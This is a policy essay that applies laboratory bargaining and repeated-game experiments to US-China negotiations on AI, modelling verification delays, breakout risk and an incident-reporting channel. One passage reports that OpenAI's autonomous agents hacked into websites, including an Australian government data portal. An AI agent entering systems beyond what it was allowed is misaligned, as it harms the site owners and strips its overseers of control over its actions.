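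Archival evidence has its own weaknesses. Researchers can test how much a volunteer cares about others before she bargains, but they have to infer a dead foreign minister's disposition from letters and decisions that may also be part of what they are trying to explain. Governments also choose which talks to enter and which papers to release. Sheffer and colleagues raise the same problem with legislative bargaining, most of which happens in private.

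Crisis wargames resemble negotiations more than surveys do. Teams of experts act as a government's advisers in an invented emergency, argue among themselves and choose a response. If organizers run the same scenario many times and change one detail at random, such as whether an inspector has confirmed a violation, they can measure the effect of that detail. This takes many experts. Suppose a confirmed violation raised the share of teams that retaliate from 30 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect, organizers would need about 84 games, or about 500 people with six experts in each game. The players would also know that nobody could die or lose an election, so how often they escalate would still be a poor forecast of what a cabinet does.

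Officials are hard to recruit, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could play thousands of games a day in their place. Matching the officials' average answers would not be enough to justify this substitution. Elites in LeVeck and colleagues' game offered $43 and demanded $31 on average, but because individuals varied, roughly 29 percent of random pairs would have failed to agree. A model that always offered $43 and demanded $31 would match both averages but predict no failures.

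A better test would compare how officials and models respond to a change in the scenario. It would need to use unpublished results, since a model trained on the published article might reproduce its findings. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each new model and each new kind of scenario. Without such a test, a model's choices are evidence only about the model. They could still matter if governments began to take advice from models in a crisis.

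### Which results travel

The findings most likely to hold for governments are that cooperation rises when another round is likely and both sides expect reciprocity, and that it falls when everyone knows which round is last. This pattern appears across many experiments with different payoffs, and it has a clear explanation that doesn't depend on students' kindness. The card dealers showed part of it when they didn't know anyone was watching. The tendency to treat opponents worse than one's own side also looks fairly robust, since politicians in five countries showed it.

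The exact rates from the laboratory are the least likely results to carry over, because they depend on the payoffs, the partner and the wording. There is no reason to expect 43 percent of the gains from an AI treaty to be on offer, 29 percent of talks to fail, or 88 percent of governments to start by cooperating. The differences between elites and students, and between groups and individuals, fall between these rates and the results most likely to carry over. Both differences could well persist among diplomats, but the one between elites and students is small compared with the effect of changing the partner, and the one between groups and individuals has already reversed in the laboratory.

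Hafner-Burton suggests using students who score high on the traits that matter, such as strategic reasoning, in place of elites. This may work for questions about which treaties to join, but not for ultimatum games, where those traits don't explain why elites demanded more.

Repeating existing experiments would not settle the rest either. A formal framework that the political scientist Scott Tyson helped develop shows that researchers cannot, in general, learn from replication whether results hold in other settings, and that replication can mislead them if they ignore how the studies were designed. For example, a second ultimatum game with American officials would mostly confirm how they play that game.

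A more useful research program would test the same officials in a series of settings, each one step closer to a real negotiation. They would first play a repeated dilemma alone, then as representatives with written instructions, then in delegations against officials from another country. If a likely next round affected their choices in the same direction at every step, there would be good reason to expect the same effect in a real negotiation. If the effect vanished once the officials had instructions, researchers would know where the laboratory result stops carrying over.

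The last step would be an experiment in real talks with low stakes. International bodies hold many technical negotiations, for example on standards. Organizers could randomly choose which ones include a neutral inspector from the start, then record which agreements the parties signed and kept. Because the governments would have to consent, they would know they were being studied, and the experiment would lose the secrecy that made the card show so informative.

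## What the evidence implies for negotiations on AI

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI emergencies and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted a limit on the AI systems it may build. The experiments suggest which kinds of agreement would be easier to keep, though nobody can yet check this against an AI treaty that governments kept or broke.

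### AI diplomacy in December 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI by China and others, while the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the Chinese side wanted an end to export controls, and concludes that the talks made no meaningful progress.

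In September 2026 American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese State Council "in November". The White House also used the term "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

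*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave November 27 as the date of the next round. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

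The American government has also made an agreement with its own industry. On September 29, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). When officials met the firms again on December 3 to set dates, the firms agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). No Chinese firm signed the accord, and its first deadlines have yet to pass, so it provides little evidence so far on whether firms keep such promises.

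Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He is predicting that the two countries won't sign a treaty, not that they would break one if they did.

### Two governments and many firms

On November 20 Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he is right, limiting the most advanced systems would resemble a two-player prisoner's dilemma. This favors an agreement, because two players can sustain cooperation more easily than larger groups can.

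But companies build the systems, so each government would be promising on behalf of several firms. If each of six firms had a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, there would be a 74 percent chance that all six complied. At 90 percent each, that chance would be 53 percent. An American negotiator would then face a 47 percent risk of default, close to the 50 percent risk that made elites less willing to join a trade agreement in the study by Hafner-Burton and colleagues.

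Their sample is also closer to the real negotiators than one might expect, since it included senior Treasury officials, and the Treasury secretary leads the American side. They note that a change in technology can leave a government unable to comply, and that it can be unclear whether a government failed to comply or chose not to.

The White House accord therefore matters for diplomacy even though it has no foreign party. If auditors could show that the firms were under control, an American negotiator could credibly promise more to China. A limit that covered only the few largest data centers would also help, because fewer people could break it.

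### Agreements without an end date

The experiments support open-ended agreements, because cooperation collapses in the last round when everyone knows it is the last. An AI treaty should therefore renew automatically instead of expiring on a fixed date.

Withdrawal clauses can bring back a fixed end date. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice, say a year ahead. Once a government gives notice, both sides know when the last round will be, and backward induction predicts that they will stop complying immediately. Embrey and colleagues' students cooperated more than that, and in the easiest game most experienced players still opened with cooperation. Restraint might therefore last for some months of a notice period, but neither government should rely on it near the end.

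Regular talks matter mainly as evidence that the relationship will continue. They don't amount to a repeated game, because a delegation gives up nothing by attending a meeting. The November summit went ahead despite the new chip rule, which gives officials some reason to expect that the relationship will survive the next quarrel too.

### How long a breach stays hidden

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Monitoring would be very hard, since a missile launched by a machine looks the same from outside as one an officer approved. A limit on computing power is easier to monitor, but inspectors might still need months to learn what a data center was doing.

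The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show how much a delay matters. In the open-ended game, the victim sees a defection at once and retaliates in the next round. Now let the breach stay hidden for *k* rounds. The cheat gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, so δᵏ must be at least 0.5, and δ must be at least 0.5 to the power 1/*k*.

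The belief threshold is how likely the other side must be to reciprocate for cooperation to be worthwhile, and it changes in the same way. A player who trusts a cheat now gets 0 for *k* rounds before finding out, so the threshold becomes (1 − δᵏ)/(3δᵏ − 1). It is below 50 percent only if δᵏ is above 0.6. This second condition matters because people in laboratory experiments rarely cooperate when the threshold is above 50 percent.

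| Rounds before the victim sees the breach | δ needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium | δ needed for 50 percent trust to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

δᵏ is the weight a government now gives to the moment when punishment would begin, and it must be at least half for a treaty to hold. A government that cares half as much about a benefit five years away as about one today has no reason to cheat if it expects its rival to find out within five years, but it does have a reason if it expects to stay hidden for six.

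Verification can deter cheating without catching every breach quickly. If inspectors have a probability *d* of discovering a breach in each round, a government will keep the treaty when δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d*). At *d* = 0.25, discovery takes four rounds on average and δ must be at least 0.80, which is easier to meet than the 0.84 needed when a breach always stays hidden for exactly four. Surprise inspections therefore deter better than a timetable with the same average delay, because a cheat might be caught early. A patient government with a δ of 0.9 would keep the treaty even if inspectors had only about an 11 percent chance per round. This is a much lower standard than the one Dodge and Hochberg seem to have in mind when they call effective verification impossible.

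The model leaves out several things that could change these numbers:

- Detection is useful only if someone responds, so in practice *k* has to include the time it takes to convince a cabinet and its allies, which may be longer than the time it takes to find the evidence.
- A hidden program may pay nothing until it produces a finished system. That makes the early rounds of cheating less tempting than the model assumes and the last one more tempting.
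- Inspectors make false accusations. At a δ of 0.9, unbroken cooperation is worth 30. If each round brings a 10 percent chance of a false alarm that ends the treaty for good, it is worth only about 20.5. Cheating is worth 14 if the victim sees it at once, so the treaty still holds, but it loses a third of its value. Faster detection that produces many more false alarms could be a bad trade, unless the parties agree to investigate before they retaliate.
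- A breach might win the whole contest before anyone discovers it.

### The prize and the last round

"Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said at the same November press conference. A leader who believes this thinks that a successful breach could bring a lead that no punishment would reverse. If each hidden round gives the cheat a probability *r* of such a lead, the condition becomes

(δ(1 − *r*))ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

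With a δ of 0.95 and no chance of a decisive lead, the treaty survives even if a breach can stay hidden for 13 rounds. When that chance, *r*, is 0.1, the treaty survives only if inspectors find the breach within four rounds, and when *r* is 0.3, within one round. Inspections that are fast enough today may be far too slow once developers are close to a decisive system, so a treaty should make them more frequent as capabilities rise.

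According to the last-round argument, each side should start racing now because a decisive system will eventually arrive. The laboratory evidence supports part of this. Governments that knew breakout was a month away would probably cooperate no more than Embrey and colleagues' students did in a known last round. But the students learned to defect earlier only gradually, over many games, and governments will play this game only once.

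No one knows when breakout will come, either. Let *h* be the probability in each round that it arrives, after which both sides race and get 1 in every later round. Even though everyone is certain that breakout will come eventually, cooperation is still an equilibrium as long as δ(1 − *h*) is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.8, *h* can be as high as 37.5 percent. For 50 percent trust in the other side to be enough, *h* can be at most 25 percent, which means an average wait of four rounds. An unknown end date makes future rounds count for less, but it doesn't make cooperation unravel from the start. The calculation assumes that neither side is ahead when breakout comes, and a government that expects to be behind would be more tempted to cheat early.

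The two governments could still disagree about *h*. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, said at a forum in Hong Kong that AI systems have already begun to help improve their successors, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. If Washington put *h* at 10 percent and Beijing at 40, Beijing would have no reason to hold back at a δ of 0.8, and once it learned this, neither would Washington. Bessent expected the November talks to cover methods for testing models before release. Shared tests could narrow the gap between the two estimates. They could also show one side that the other was closer than it had thought, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such openness makes a hostile race more dangerous.

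The danger of a race could help governments reach an agreement, just as the threat of ruin restrained the groups in Wolf and colleagues' games of Chicken. Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that development matters above all, but that restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. He seems to see those systems as a shared danger and the rest of AI as a prize. Two governments that thought like him would find it easier to agree on limits for those systems than on a general slowdown.

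### Negotiators who answer to leaders

Bessent and He Lifeng are better matched than the delegations in Geneva, since both are senior economic officials who have negotiated with each other before. Each answers to a powerful leader. Asked in November about disagreements over China policy, Bessent said the administration was committed to following Trump's instructions (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The Southampton and Amsterdam experiments on people who act for a group suggest that the talks will be tougher than if the two men were acting for themselves. But answering to a leader could help after an agreement is signed, if the leader's instructions are to keep it.

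Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks could increase the penalty for a breach. If a trade relationship worth 1 point per round to each side also ended when a breach was detected, δᵏ would have to be at least 0.4 instead of 0.5. With a delay of four rounds, the required δ would fall from 0.84 to 0.80. The drawback is that a dispute over tariffs could also end the AI agreement.

The Carnegie Endowment opposes one form of linkage, easing US controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. The repeated game suggests a reason for caution, because the United States could not take back delivered chips if China later broke those commitments. By contrast, a provider can cut off remote access to chips in American data centers the same day. Such access would work somewhat like the refundable deposits that made threats more believable in Quek's experiment. However, current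 American policy is moving the other way, and Chinese developers could use the access to catch up before any breach.

Unequal terms are more likely to keep a country from signing an agreement than to make it break one. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The same article reported the view that nuclear talks among China, Russia and the United States would be unfair because China's arsenal is so much smaller. A freeze on computing power at today's levels would invite the same complaint. Chinese officials may or may not bargain like the elites in LeVeck and colleagues' game, but an American negotiator who assumes that Beijing will accept any deal that leaves it better off than no deal is relying on the prediction that fit those elites worst. Identical bans on a few dangerous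 capabilities would be easier to present as fair than a cap that preserves the American lead.

### Suspicion and the incident channel

The September agreement on an incident channel bears most directly on mutual suspicion. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argues, in an article The Straits Times quotes, that if an American company's agents got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would show that it wasn't attacking.

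A telephone call would prove little if it came after the Chinese had found the intruders, because an attacker would also call it an accident. An early call is better evidence. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. If 80 percent of governments would report an accident before the victim noticed it, and 10 percent of attackers would report their intrusions that early, an early report should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 percent to 11 percent. Silence should raise it to 82 percent. The channel would therefore work best with a rule requiring prompt reports, and both governments would have to follow it even for minor incidents, so that each could treat silence as evidence of an attack.

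Such a rule needs a definition of an incident, and the announced texts don't include one. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. The idea has some support in China. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that AI could have mandatory incident reports, as civil aviation does.

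The Shenzhen understanding on military AI will probably do less to build trust, because neither leader gave anything up to make it. The new chip rule was costly and visible. If people give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones, as Kim's respondents did, Chinese officials will remember the rule longer than the understanding.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

AI companies have recently made conditional choices too. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). Altman responded in kind, as a tit-for-tat player would. But embedding evaluators costs a company far less than delaying its best model, so the episode doesn't show that either company would match a more expensive step.

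Anthropic had moved in the other direction. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No rival had promised anything in return, so this did not breach an agreement. The change fits the laboratory finding that hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally.

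Tit for tat depends on what a rival does, while Anthropic's new condition depends on how close the rival is. If every company followed such a rule, none would pause in a close race, even if all were willing to pause together. An agreement could fix this by making each party's pause conditional on the others pausing. Governments differ too much from companies for these cases to be evidence about treaties, but diplomats could face the same choice between the two kinds of condition.

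Offers of restraint can also fail because of who makes them. On November 30 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published articles urging a more cautious pace. Gong objected that scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace of AI, not calls from powerful people with interests at stake. He may be right about their motives, but Kahneman and Renshon would expect him to view some of the same proposals more favorably if a Chinese laboratory had made them.

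### Would officials keep an AI agreement?

None of the studies of elites by LeVeck, Sheffer, Friedman, Hafner-Burton and their colleagues asked anyone to keep or break an agreement on AI. Hafner-Burton and colleagues came closest, but their elites decided whether to join a trade agreement, not whether to keep one. An experiment that filled this gap would put officials and AI specialists in an AI agreement and give them a reason to leave it.

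They would play the repeated dilemma for real money, with an 80 percent chance of another round. Each player would learn of the other's breaches, and of the resulting payoffs, after one, two or four rounds. In theory, with a delay of one round, a self-interested player should cooperate if the partner is more than 14 percent likely to reciprocate. With two, the threshold is 39 percent. With four, the player should cheat even a partner who is certain to reciprocate. Officials would be more restrained than self-interest predicts if most of them kept the agreement at four rounds, and less restrained if most broke it at two while privately expecting their partner to reciprocate.

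Half of the players would see the game described as a limit on AI training between the United States and China, and the other half would see only the payoffs. Any difference between the halves would come from what people believe about AI or the rival country. With about 95 players for each delay, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in opening cooperation from 60 to 40 percent.

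Researchers would also ask the AI specialists for estimates that the officials can't give: how many months a forbidden training run could stay hidden from inspectors, and how likely it would be to produce a decisive lead in that time. If American and Chinese specialists gave similar answers, negotiators could use them to decide how often inspectors should visit. If the answers were far apart, the two governments would see different payoffs from cheating, and the dialogue would need to address that disagreement before discussing limits.
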